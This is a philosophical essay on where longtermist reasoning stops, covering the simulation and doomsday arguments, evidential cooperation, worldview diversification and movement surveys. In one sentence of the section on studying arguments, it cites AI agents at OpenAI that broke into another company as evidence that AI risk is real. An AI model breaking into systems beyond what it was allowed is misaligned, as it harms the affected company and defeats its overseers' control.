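Oesterheld argues that cooperation across the universe is usually not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the good result is likely. If a box contains a million balls and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, many of them will almost certainly be blue. Similarly, if your choice is weakly linked to the choices of a billion other beings, cooperating would almost certainly bring some extra cooperation from them.

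He is right if the links are real and mostly independent, and he grants that the comparison fails for someone who doubts the underlying assumptions. If causal theory is true, all the benefits the wager attributes to our choice disappear together. Following the wager is therefore a Pascalian gamble for someone who gives evidential theory a one-in-a-million chance, but not for someone who gives it a 30% chance.

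### How much would we do differently?

Oesterheld's practical advice is much more conventional than his argument. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and careful moral reflection, and making sure our descendants cooperate in this way, since they will be better at working out what distant agents want. He also thinks people should campaign less for values that only their own side holds, because their campaigning is evidence that their opponents elsewhere are doing the same, and the efforts may cancel out.

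For AI, he puts the most weight on ensuring that future superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory. Treutlein warns that trying to promote this kind of cooperation could worsen other risks from advanced AI. That is a strong reason for caution, since the harm could happen here while the benefit depends on a disputed theory and on agents we can't observe.

Carlsmith takes the theory seriously but wants people to act on it "very, very cautiously". Wiblin suggested to him that it gives us an extra reason to keep promises and be trustworthy. Carlsmith saw some merit in this, but warned that people can easily read into these ideas whatever they already hoped to say. For choices involving people we know, he suggested asking how much our own decision, made for this reason, would change what we expect the other person to do. Often it would change little, because we already have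 better evidence about them. If they have never thought about decision theory, our reasoning about it also makes us less like them.

Carlsmith was more open to the idea that humanity's overall conduct could be evidence about other civilisations. If people with very different values manage to share power fairly on Earth, we should be slightly more confident that others elsewhere do so too, including where those who share our values are in the minority. He called this an early-stage thought.

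The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* that evidential cooperation is "not currently one of our research priorities". The *Overview* does list later work on whether our choices resemble those of distant AIs and whether we could benefit their values.

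## What changes if we may be living in a simulation?

The earlier steps mostly assume that we live near the beginning of human history, with a long future that depends partly on what we do. The simulation argument gives a reason to doubt this. If simulated minds like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated, and our simulation may end long before anyone in it settles another star system.

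### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom's argument dates from 2003, the same year as "Astronomical Waste". Carlsmith sets it out in his thesis roughly like this:

1. A computer running the right program could have conscious experiences like ours.
2. A technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of "ancestor simulations", which recreate people at our stage of history, with a tiny part of its computing power.
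3. So at least one of these is true: (a) almost no civilisations at our stage reach maturity; (b) almost no mature civilisations spend a noticeable share of their resources on ancestor simulations; (c) almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.
4. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing in our own experience suggests which kind we are, our confidence that we are simulated should be x.
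5. So either (a) or (b) is true, or we are almost certainly simulated.

For line 2, Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history so far would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² per second, enough to run a million complete histories every second. The number of operations is this low only because the simulators would take shortcuts. They could simulate distant stars roughly, leave out fine detail inside the Earth, and edit the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake.

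Line 3 comes from a fraction. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, i the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. There are then p × i × N simulated histories for every real one, so the fraction of people like us who are simulated is:

(p × i × N) ÷ (p × i × N + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in 1,000 reaches maturity, only one in 1,000 of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a billion. That makes 1,000 simulated histories for each real one, so 99.9% of people like us are simulated. Each interested civilisation could run far more than a billion simulations, so the simulated fraction is low only if the share of civilisations that reach maturity, or the share of those that are interested, is extremely close to zero.

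The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Suppose one civilisation has 10 people and runs 1,000 simulations of them, while another has a billion people and runs none. The formula puts the share of people who are simulated at 99.8%, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author later discussed ways to fix this problem.

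Bostrom first suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, and later put the chance that we are simulated at about 20%. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* lists David Chalmers among the other philosophers who treat the idea as somewhat probable.

### Can a simulated person trust the evidence?

The simulation argument seems to undermine itself. Our estimates of what computers can do come from the physics we observe. If we are simulated, the simulators' world might have quite different physics, so we have little reason to think they have planet-sized computers. Bostrom also seems to trust science selectively, since the evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as the evidence about future computers.

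Carlsmith thinks these objections may have answers, but he avoids them by using a version of the argument that doesn't need the estimates. Its only claim is that we can't give much probability to a world where most people with experiences like ours are simulated but we are not.

Carlsmith imagines a scientist in a white room with a red button. If she is not simulated, pressing it will create a billion simulated people with exactly her experiences, each facing what looks like the same button. If she is simulated, pressing it will create nobody. She plans to press it. In her place, he would feel uncomfortable assuming that he was the original, because the billion copies would assume the same and be wrong. Slight differences between the copies, such as in the random specks of light they see, hardly matter, because nothing about her specks suggests that she is the original.

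Suppose we give a 20% chance to a world with 999,999 simulated people like us for each unsimulated one. The chance that we are unsimulated people in such a world is then at most a millionth of 20%, or 1 in 5 million. We could accept a nearly 20% chance of being simulated or lower the 20%, and Carlsmith leaves that choice open. But lowering it just to avoid the conclusion looks dogmatic, as if the scientist decided that her button must be about to malfunction.

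According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of a paper by Teruji Thomas, Bostrom's argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. Thomas argues that even a weak belief is enough. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody is simulated and a 1% chance that there are a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one. In the second case, we must be a billion times as likely to be simulated as not. Overall, we are at least ten million times as likely to be simulated as not. Carlsmith replies that we needn't keep the 1%, because whoever estimated it hadn't yet considered the simulation argument.

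In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Carlsmith gave other reasons to hesitate. The argument relies on ratios, which are hard to define if there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people. It also resembles an argument that we are "Boltzmann brains", observers that form by chance from random fluctuations of matter and fall apart a moment later. Carlsmith is confident that he isn't one and takes the resemblance as a warning sign.

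### Why are we so early?

The doomsday argument casts doubt on a vast future, and it doesn't involve simulations. It depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which Carlsmith illustrates with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a white room if it lands heads, or a million people in identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

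- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers you could have been. Everyone in the group wakes up in a white room whichever way the coin lands, so the chance of heads is still one in two.
- The self-indication assumption tells you to favour worlds that contain more people with your evidence. Tails creates a million times as many, so the chance of heads is about one in a million.

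The doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption to the order in which people are born. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 1% chance that 10³⁰ will. A random person has a 50% chance of being among the first 100 billion in the short history, but only a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance in the long one. Being among the first 100 billion therefore lowers the probability of the long history from 1% to about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰, and its contribution to the expected number of lives falls from 10²⁸ to about 2 billion. Imagining an even longer history doesn't raise that contribution, because a history with a thousand times as many people makes our position a thousand times less likely.

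This argument fails under the self-indication assumption, because both histories contain the same 100 billion early people, so being early is no evidence for either. Carlsmith prefers this assumption, partly because the self-sampling assumption has bizarre consequences. For example, someone who sees a boulder rolling towards a puppy could make themselves expect the boulder to leap out of the way, just by intending to create a huge number of people if it doesn't.

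But the self-indication assumption can make us extremely confident in a theory just because it implies that many people like us exist, even when other evidence counts against it. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gave the comic example of a universe filled with copies of that conversation. The rule also favours worlds where many civilisations reach our stage and then fail to spread through space, and worlds with many simulations of people like us. So neither rule leaves us with the simple picture in which we live at the start of a vast future.

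According to Carlsmith, anthropic reasoning, simulations and infinite ethics helped lead Cotra to question whether longtermism should be effective altruism's only priority. She had been more willing to commit fully to the astronomical waste argument before she saw that similar reasoning led to "a place weirder than I am comfortable with". She then had more sympathy for people who had become uncomfortable one step earlier.

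### A hundredfold discount

Suppose we are 99% sure that we live in a simulation that will end within a century. If only unsimulated people can affect a future of 10³⁰ lives, the expected stakes fall by a factor of 100:

0.01 × 10³⁰ = 10²⁸.

This hardly affects the comparison with bednets. To be better than bednets, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 4 × 10²², instead of 1 in 4 × 10²⁴.

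The main argument for carrying on as before is that we would have much more influence if we were not simulated. Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that, for this reason, an impartial altruist can reasonably act as if they are unsimulated, as a first approximation. Brian Tomasik's essay *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) quotes a blunter version, which says that someone who thinks they are Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because their actions matter a lot if they are right.

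However, the arithmetic works only if the chance that we are simulated stays at 99% however large the future might be.

### When larger futures mean more simulations

A civilisation with a thousand times as much computing power can run a thousand times as many simulations of its past. A larger possible future makes influencing it more valuable, but it may also contain more simulated people who wrongly believe they can influence it, which makes it less likely that we can. Tomasik argues that these two effects largely cancel.

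Tomasik compares an action that helps soon with one aimed at the far future. Someone could replace lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, or persuade people that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals. Replacing lawns helps even in a simulation, as long as the simulation includes the insects and runs for a few decades. He assumes that the persuasion helps only if we are not in a simulation.

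Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, N the amount in an average civilisation's whole future, and F the fraction of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets at our stage. There are then N × F ÷ E simulated planets for each real one, so our chance of being on a real one is E ÷ (E + N × F). A larger N means more future experience is at stake if our planet is real, but it also makes it less likely that our planet is real.

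Tomasik also includes T, how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount of present experience, and D, a discount because the far future is harder to influence. The value of far-future action divided by the value of near-term action is:

(T × D) ÷ (E/N + F)

His rough guesses are 10,000 for T, 1 in 1,000 for D and 1 in a million for F. On these figures:

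| Size of the future compared with the near term (N/E) | Simulated planets per real one | Far-future advantage if there are no simulations | Far-future advantage with simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.001 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10³¹ | 10⁷ |

Once simulated planets greatly outnumber real ones, a larger future adds almost nothing to the advantage.

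Far-future action is still ten million times better, and Tomasik thinks it would probably remain better under a more careful analysis. But other inputs could reverse the result. If future experiences mattered no more than present ones (T = 1) and D were 1 in 10 million, near-term action would be ten times better. F is especially uncertain. Tomasik says it could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵, and at 10⁻¹⁵ far-future action would be 10¹⁶ times better.

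A longtermist might answer that there is some chance that nobody runs such simulations, in which case the far future matters 10³¹ times as much as the near term. Tomasik's reply assumes that our choices and our copies' choices go together. If simulations exist, then on the table's largest figures, a near-term good deed happens on 10²⁴ simulated planets at once. A 1% chance that they exist is then enough to limit the far future's advantage to a factor of about a billion. Someone who follows causal decision theory gets the same result by using the self-indication assumption, which makes a world with 10²⁴ extra Earths about 10²⁴ times more likely. The cancellation argument is weakest here, because anyone who rejects both ideas can keep nearly all of the original stakes.

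It also matters whether helping identical people in a thousand identical simulations counts for more than helping them once. Tomasik thinks it does, and that most simulations would differ in small ways anyway. He worries more that near-term projects could backfire. For example, reducing the number of insects in our world might free up computing power, which the simulators might use to run more worlds full of insects.

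Someone who denies that simulated minds are conscious avoids the whole argument, but can then no longer count the digital minds that make up most of the 10³⁰ future lives. A longtermist who relies on those minds therefore can't easily reject line 1 of Bostrom's argument.

So this step can lead someone back towards the near-term aims they gave up earlier. One of those aims, protecting people alive today from AI, still makes sense if the simulation lasts long enough for the danger to arise. But the extra reason to prevent extinction, for the sake of distant generations, becomes weaker. Pablo Stafforini, whom Tomasik quotes, concluded that extinction is much less serious than it seemed if our descendants might run ancestor simulations.

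### Advice for simulated people

Robin Hanson advised people who may be simulated to care less about the future and "live more for today". As Tomasik explains, Hanson also thought some simulations might contain very few people. His example is a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, made for one guest from the future. It might last a single night and include only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. Someone in such a world has less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because neither their retirement nor Ethiopia would be simulated.

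Tomasik accepts only a little of this. With the same computing power, a civilisation could run billions of simulations of one person instead of one simulation of everybody. But few civilisations would choose to simulate any particular person alone, whereas many might simulate whole populations that include that person. He concludes that the possibility of single-person simulations justifies giving at most slightly more weight to people we can observe directly.

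Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that the standard argument doesn't imply, as some people think, that someone with an unusually important life, such as Elon Musk, has more reason to think he is simulated. Suppose one possible world has no simulations, and another has a thousand simulations of our whole era and a million extra ones of Musk. In the second world, Musk and a janitor in Des Moines should both be almost certain that they are simulated. But the argument gives Musk no more reason than the janitor to think that he lives in the second world.

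Carlsmith also finds it frightening that powerful people might take their importance as a sign that nothing around them is real. He gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It would have been terrible if Petrov had decided that such a pivotal moment must be simulated and tried to make it interesting. The risk of killing real people by mistake is a strong reason to keep acting as if other people are real.

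The philosopher Preston Greene worries that we could give simulators a reason to shut us down. For example, if we create simulations of our own, the one we live in may need too much computing power to keep running. Greene argues that this risk gives us a reason to doubt that developing simulation technology would be good in expectation. If other civilisations reason the same way, few will run simulations, which makes it less likely that we are in one. Greene applies similar reasoning to physics experiments that look for signs of a simulation, because running them might lead the simulators to end ours.

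Nobody knows what simulators would want, though. They might shut down a simulation if its inhabitants discover them, or they might get bored and shut it down if its inhabitants never look. Without evidence about their motives, neither possibility seems like a good basis for deciding which experiments to run.

### Who stops here

Some people stop at line 4, arguing that someone who sees real stars has better evidence than someone who sees fake ones, even if their experiences are identical. Carlsmith reports Chalmers's reply that seeing a zebra is normally good evidence of a zebra, but not for someone who learns that most zoos contain holograms. Similarly, learning that most people like us are simulated would weaken the evidence of our own eyes. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how likely it is that most people like us are simulated.

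Carlsmith says his gut reaction is disbelief, especially when he considers that the stars might be fake. But he knows of no obvious flaw in his version of the argument, and he wants people to investigate it further without basing their plans on it.

He would leave questions about infinite ethics to wiser descendants. He notes in his thesis that this may not work for questions about simulations, because if we are in one, those descendants may never exist.

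## How have people and organisations stopped in practice?

Many people reach a step where they can't refute the argument but don't intend to follow it, as Carlsmith has with the simulation argument. They then need some other way to decide how much influence the argument should have. The best-known method comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which planned to give away billions of dollars and whose staff took several conflicting outlooks seriously.

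### Giving each outlook a share

Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, set out the method in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. Diversifying means putting significant resources behind each worldview one finds highly plausible. *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization* lists three that the foundation found especially salient: a long-termist one, a near-termist one that counts only humans, and a near-termist one that also counts animals.

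Karnofsky begins with the case against diversifying. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys:

200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years.

The $100 that saves one human year would therefore buy 10,000 hen-years. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still think the campaigns are 100 times better, while someone who thinks chickens don't matter should think the campaigns are worthless. The two options are roughly equal only for someone who values a human year about 10,000 times as much as a hen-year. So one option is probably far better than the other, and a donor who wants only to maximise expected good has a reason to guess which one and fund only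 that.

Karnofsky's first reply is that extra money does less and less. In fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one does five times as much good with a tenth of the budget as each of the others. If an ordinary worldview does 1 unit of good with its tenth:

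- Everything to the best worldview: 5 × 2 = 10.
- A tenth to each: 5 + 9 = 14.

On these figures, concentrating is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepted that his reply probably fails when one worldview is ahead by orders of magnitude, which is what longtermists claim. In her 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that on the longtermist view, the future is perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. A longtermist would therefore choose even a very small chance of helping the future over bednets, or save the money until something better came along. Cotra thought diminishing returns explained why the foundation funded both AI safety and biosecurity, but not why it also funded bednets.

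To hold back claims of that size, the donor has to stop multiplying by the stakes. Imagine a budget of $100 million divided by confidence alone:

| Outlook | Donor's confidence | Stakes it claims | Confidence × stakes | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the near term | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | $50 million |
| Animals in the near term | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | $30 million |
| The long-term future | 20% | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $20 million |

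A donor who multiplies stakes by probability gives everything to the long-term future, while one who divides the budget in proportion to confidence gives it $20 million, even if someone raises the stakes to 10³⁰. Under the second method, Pascal's mugger can't get more money by promising more. If the donor's confidence in him is 1 in 10 quadrillion, he gets a millionth of a cent.

Karnofsky justifies giving each outlook a share by appealing to a bargain. Suppose ten people with different values don't yet know which of them will become rich. They could agree that whoever does will give a tenth of the money to each person's cause. If a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good for a cause and all of it does 2, the agreement halves the good the rich person can do for their own cause. But all ten should still sign, because each is then certain of 1 unit instead of having a one in ten chance of 2,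 or 0.2 in expectation.

Cotra calls such bargains fairness agreements, and their terms depend heavily on what people know when they sign. Suppose the only threat to humanity turned out to be an asteroid with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing us. A longtermist would have agreed beforehand to give up most of their money in such a safe world in return for more in a dangerous one. But if people sign before they know how big the universe is, the longtermist should give up almost all influence in almost every possible universe to gain more in the very largest. Cotra tentatively suggested using such agreements to allocate about a quarter of the money. Her favourite version started from what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected around 2010, so that an outlook gains money when its opportunities turn out better than expected, as opportunities to help chickens did. Her interviewer, Robert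 Wiblin, rightly found it strange to give those people's expectations special authority.

Someone also has to decide which outlooks to include. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy didn't include the view that charity begins at home, and she was unsure about two others, economic growth and better civic institutions. If every outlook gets an equal share, longtermists could get two shares instead of one by splitting into an outlook focused on preventing extinction and another focused on preventing suffering. Setting each outlook's share by how much confidence it gets prevents this, but nobody knows how to check the confidence figures.

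Several of Karnofsky's reasons have little to do with ethics. A foundation with experienced staff in several fields can change direction quickly and advise more kinds of donors. Journalists find its motives easier to understand if some of its causes are familiar, and staff find it a more interesting place to work. Cotra added that a foundation that put everything into one distant goal might never find out whether it had been right, and its failure could discredit careful philanthropy in general. These are good reasons for a large foundation, but Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

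### Chappell's subagents

Richard Yetter Chappell's 2026 essay *The train to crazy town* extends the idea to individuals. He imagines a person who divides resources among several "subagents", each acting for one outlook and funded roughly in proportion to that outlook's credibility. One looks out for shrimp, one for the long-term future and one for reliable ways to help people today. Each moral theory guides a subagent rather than the person directly.

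Chappell wants to avoid both gullibility and dogmatism. People who accept every argument they can't refute are easily fooled by anyone cleverer, but simply trusting common sense can also go badly wrong, as it did when common sense permitted slavery. Splitting resources among different outlooks limits the damage in both cases, because a foolish outlook wastes only its own share and a neglected truth gets at least some support. Chappell grants that a perfect reasoner might do better by weighing the stakes, but he thinks people do this too badly to risk it.

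Limiting an outlook's budget doesn't stop its supporters from doing something terrible with the money they have. Chappell warns of a longtermist who said he would take a bet like Hurka's, which doubles the world's value or destroys it at nearly even odds, and who later went to prison after gambling with customers' deposits. Chappell doesn't name him, but this is clearly Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chappell thinks such gambles, like stealing in order to give, should be discussed in philosophy seminars but not acted on. He argues that people who think they have found a justified exception to an ordinary moral rule are usually mistaken and can't tell when they are, so even someone who cares only about consequences should expect breaking the rule to do harm. He would allow only exceptions that common sense would recognise, such as lying to a murderer about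 where his victim is.

This addition is valuable because a fraud can begin with a very small budget. Protection against fraud has to come from the belief that the crime wouldn't work. Rejecting consequentialism wouldn't provide the same protection, according to Chappell, since most of its critics also allow people to break rules when enough is at stake.

Chappell admits that the division of resources is somewhat arbitrary. He isn't sure that stakes could affect it without the largest ones dominating again. Deciding whether a speculative claim is credible enough to get a subagent also takes judgement.

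It is also unclear who should diversify. Chappell doesn't discourage a person from putting everything into shrimp welfare, because society spends so little on it that the person's donations make society's overall spending more balanced. A commenter replied that this might apply to Coefficient Giving too. The foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, which is only about 0.001% of what the world produces in a year. If society's balance is what matters, perhaps even this foundation should fund only the most neglected outlook it finds credible. The best answer is probably Karnofsky's, that one small field can't use so much money well. Another commenter thought that almost all decision-makers in effective altruism are too small to run into diminishing returns. He still favoured diversification, but thought it needed a different justification.

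### Studying an argument without acting on it

Carlsmith sets a higher bar for acting on a strange argument than for taking an interest in it. Chappell gives a reason to separate the two. He finds that his students reason especially badly about eating meat and giving to charity, because they feel they have to defend what they already do. If they could say that they probably ought to change but haven't got round to it, they would have less reason to fool themselves. A commenter on the essay cited Descartes as a precedent, since he kept his ethical conduct the same while he investigated what he could know for certain.

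The same commenter thought that people must eventually resolve the tension between what they know and what they do. Setting a standard that no argument could ever meet amounts to refusing to be persuaded. One reasonable requirement is evidence from outside the argument. Worry about AI once rested almost entirely on reasoning about systems nobody had built, but now there are real incidents to study, such as the agents at OpenAI that broke into another company. Nobody has comparable evidence about what infinite value requires of us.

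### Leaving the question to wiser successors

Carlsmith does draw one practical conclusion from his confusion, which is that we should keep our options open. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he distinguished welfare longtermism, which focuses on the wellbeing of the finite number of future people we might affect, from wisdom longtermism, which aims more broadly at a wise and capable civilisation. He treats the welfare of future people as a minimum estimate of what is at stake. His reason for keeping options open is that if something stranger matters more, a wiser civilisation should be better able to deal with it. He fears that people who overestimate how well they understand the universe will try to commit humanity to one vision of the future.

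A simple model shows when this makes sense. Suppose humanity has to choose between two plans. One is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, and we have no idea which is which, so choosing now is worth 0.5. If waiting costs a tenth of the value, and our successors would choose correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Waiting is better if they would be right more than about 56% of the time. They need to be only somewhat wiser than we are, but they must also want to act on what they learn.

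Carlsmith also borrows Bostrom's image of someone digging a hole by hand while a bulldozer is on its way. If humanity's understanding is about to advance very quickly, he argues, we should concentrate on decisions that can't wait until then. He acknowledges that this approach is "not perfectly safe" and says people should give up hoping for a theory that guarantees they won't do harm.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar proposal with more confidence: longtermists can leave it to better-equipped descendants to deal with atoms, hidden minds and anything else that may matter. He also accounts for heaven, since each extra future person may add infinite value if God gives people eternal life.

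The critics doubted that human survival would be good on all these theories, and they also questioned whether we know how to help. Ian Turner thought we should learn from AI that people with good intentions can make things worse. Vasco Grilo responded to a comparison between humanity and a person at the very start of life. He wrote that a newborn who wanted to maximise its lifelong wellbeing couldn't do anything differently from any other newborn. Grilo thinks humans have enough foresight to try to help animals, but he doubts that we can predict what will help our descendants once they have filled the universe.

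A commenter called tobycrisford made a more technical objection. If unlikely but enormous futures dominate the calculation, it doesn't recommend reducing existential risk in general. It recommends reducing the risk in worlds where enormous futures are possible. Suppose a donor can lower the chance of extinction in one of two ways:

- By 2 percentage points, in futures where 10¹⁴ people would live on Earth: 0.02 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹² lives.
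- By a millionth of a percentage point, in futures where 10³⁰ people would fill the galaxy: 10⁻⁸ × 10³⁰ = 10²² lives.

The calculation favours the second by a factor of 5 billion, although the first is two million times as likely to save humanity. The proposal therefore leads to another strange gamble, which is what it was meant to prevent.

These criticisms apply more to Bentham's Bulldog than to Carlsmith, who doesn't claim that we can set our priorities with one calculation. The newborn comparison also goes too far, because adults can identify some events that would ruin almost any later plan, such as everyone dying or a dictator ruling forever. But someone who expects the future to consist mostly of misery won't agree that everyone dying is such an event, so keeping options open isn't an entirely neutral goal.

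### Refusing to play

Scott Alexander's way of stopping needs much less theory. Chappell recounts that in 2015 Alexander faced a dilemma about animals much like Karnofsky's. Either animals don't matter at all, or they outweigh every other moral concern, because the true exchange rate is very unlikely to fall in the narrow range where animals and other concerns balance. Karnofsky's foundation responded by dividing its money, while Alexander chose to "safeword out" of the whole line of reasoning for the sake of his sanity.

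He later reacted similarly to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. According to McLaughlin, Alexander described the position he would take if he had to play "the philosophy game", but wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to play it. McLaughlin thought Alexander was right to doubt that his compromise would avoid every absurd result.

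Alexander has also written about "epistemic learned helplessness", which means learning to doubt one's own judgement about difficult questions. This doubt has a sound basis in probability. Suppose one strange argument in ten is correct, and a reader finds no flaw in 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the mistaken ones. Out of 100 such arguments, the reader will find no flaw in 9 correct ones and 54 mistaken ones, so an argument in which they find no flaw has only a one in seven chance of being correct.

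That is a good reason not to believe it, but a one-in-seven chance is still more than enough to persuade someone who multiplies it by 10³⁰ lives. Doubting their own judgement therefore stops people only if they also refuse to let the largest stakes decide. The habit can also block good arguments. Someone who had never let an unfamiliar argument change their conduct would not have helped the movement against slavery. Alexander applies the habit selectively, since he takes the danger from AI seriously.

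Chappell calls Alexander's response "pretty good" and offers diversification as a principled basis for it. McLaughlin, who thinks some values can't be compared, argues that a related position isn't anti-intellectual, because looking for the limits of moral theory is a serious intellectual task. A refusal is easiest to defend when it comes with an account of where those limits are, which Alexander's mostly lacks.

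People outside the movement may refuse much earlier. Stephen Bush, a journalist at the Financial Times, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and complained that MacAskill was trying to win readers over to a thought experiment he didn't fully endorse himself. To Bush, the book's arguments seemed to imply that his decision not to have children was immoral, although MacAskill denied that they did. McLaughlin thought it reasonable for a reader like Bush to see where the arguments led and reject the whole approach.

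### What surveys and budgets show

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey asked people in the movement how much support different causes should get. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents thought each cause should receive significant resources or more. Mental health came last, with 19% rating it a top or near-top priority. Over a third of respondents put climate change near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or nothing. Most respondents therefore seem to diversify too, though they were not allocating real money and could support every cause without giving anything up.

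Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, and support for longtermist causes has grown since. In one round, 63.6% of respondents prioritised longtermist causes and 46.8% prioritised near-termist ones, so at least 10% prioritised both.

Moss and Schmiess found that support for longtermist causes rises with people's involvement in the movement. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* saw the same pattern in data from 2022. Highly engaged people gave higher priority to AI risk and biosecurity, and lower priority to global poverty. They may have heard more arguments and been convinced. People who dislike those priorities may also drift away, and those who remain may adopt their friends' opinions. The survey can't show which of these explanations is correct.

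Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a separate survey that asked how promising each cause was. The team that ran it replied to the commenter that the commenter's survey seemed to have asked how much funding each cause should get. Someone could call every cause promising without contradicting themselves.

Respondents to these surveys are volunteers from within the movement, so the results don't represent the public, or even everyone who works on AI safety. The cause a person names also doesn't show where they stop, since someone may rank AI first because they expect 10³⁰ future lives or simply because they don't want to die. On the later steps, Moss and Schmiess mention preventing s-risks only among the other causes that respondents suggested, along with anti-ageing research.

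Spending is also hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving's total of over $1 billion doesn't show how much went to each worldview. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis of grants by several large effective altruist funders through 2025. The analysis first reported a shift from global health towards AI and other longtermist priorities, but its conclusions were later revised, so that trend isn't firm evidence either. Cotra's 2021 description of her colleagues may be more informative. She guessed that those most favourable to longtermism would give it at most about twice the share that those least favourable would, and she didn't know of anyone there who championed fanaticism.

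80,000 Hours has become "more AI focused", as Wiblin put it in a later interview with Cotra, which 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025 and published in 2026. He said the show now hardly discusses effective altruism, because people don't need to care about shrimp or the distant future to want AI to be safe. An organisation can therefore give more attention to AI while relying on fewer of the disputed premises. (Open Philanthropy was also 80,000 Hours' largest donor in 2021, so the two organisations' priorities aren't independent evidence.)

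### People who changed their minds

Cotra had already become less willing to commit everything to longtermism after seeing where similar reasoning led. In the interview published in 2026, she said the utilitarian foundations of effective altruism look "very suspect in many ways" if you follow them far enough. She also said this bothered her much more when her working life was hard. After Karnofsky left her part of the foundation, there was less demand for the deep research she enjoyed, and she eventually took four months off. When she returned, a new manager made the work feel easier, although the philosophical problems hadn't changed.

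Cotra then moved to METR, a research organisation that measures how close AI systems are to dangerous abilities. She said she moved largely because she wanted to study one subject in depth and because of how the daily work felt, so the move should not be read as a late decision to get off the train. She still wants effective altruists to explore ideas that others find too odd, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, until those subjects no longer need their support.

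Grilo took the reasoning further by including soil nematodes in his estimates. He then became very unsure whether saving human lives increases or decreases the number of nematodes. He still uses the same method, but now recommends funding research on soil animals and microorganisms to find out.

Anthony DiGiovanni had argued that imprecise probabilities free us from any duty to accept Pascalian wagers. In a later comment on the proposal by Bentham's Bulldog, he went further and wrote that it now seemed strange to him that accepting them would even be permissible. He added that ruling them out probably requires something like bracketing, which means setting aside effects we are clueless about.

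### Arguments, tractability, reputation and comfort

An argument led to DiGiovanni's change and, in part, to Cotra's first one. But people who know the arguments well also give other reasons for stopping. Karnofsky mentions press coverage and morale, Cotra mentions her own discomfort, and Chappell says that some of his motivation may be "brute unwillingness". These statements are better evidence about motives than any table of priorities, though they come from only a few people, all of whom are used to examining their own reasoning in public.

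Tractability probably explains much of where funders stop, although this is a conjecture. A foundation can pay researchers to test AI systems, but it is much harder to say what it should fund if infinite value or distant civilisations matter most. In 2021, Cotra said that the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy was prioritising some causes that only about ten people worked on, and spent most of its effort persuading others that the work was reasonable. If a later step offered clear projects and people able to carry them out, some funders would probably support those projects without any new argument for the step.

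Reputation seems to matter more to organisations than to individuals. Wiblin described how, as AI became a large industry, some people began searching Open Philanthropy's publications for anything that might embarrass it. An organisation under that scrutiny has good reason to say little about acausal cooperation or simulated minds, whatever its staff think, so its public silence is weak evidence that its staff have rejected the arguments.

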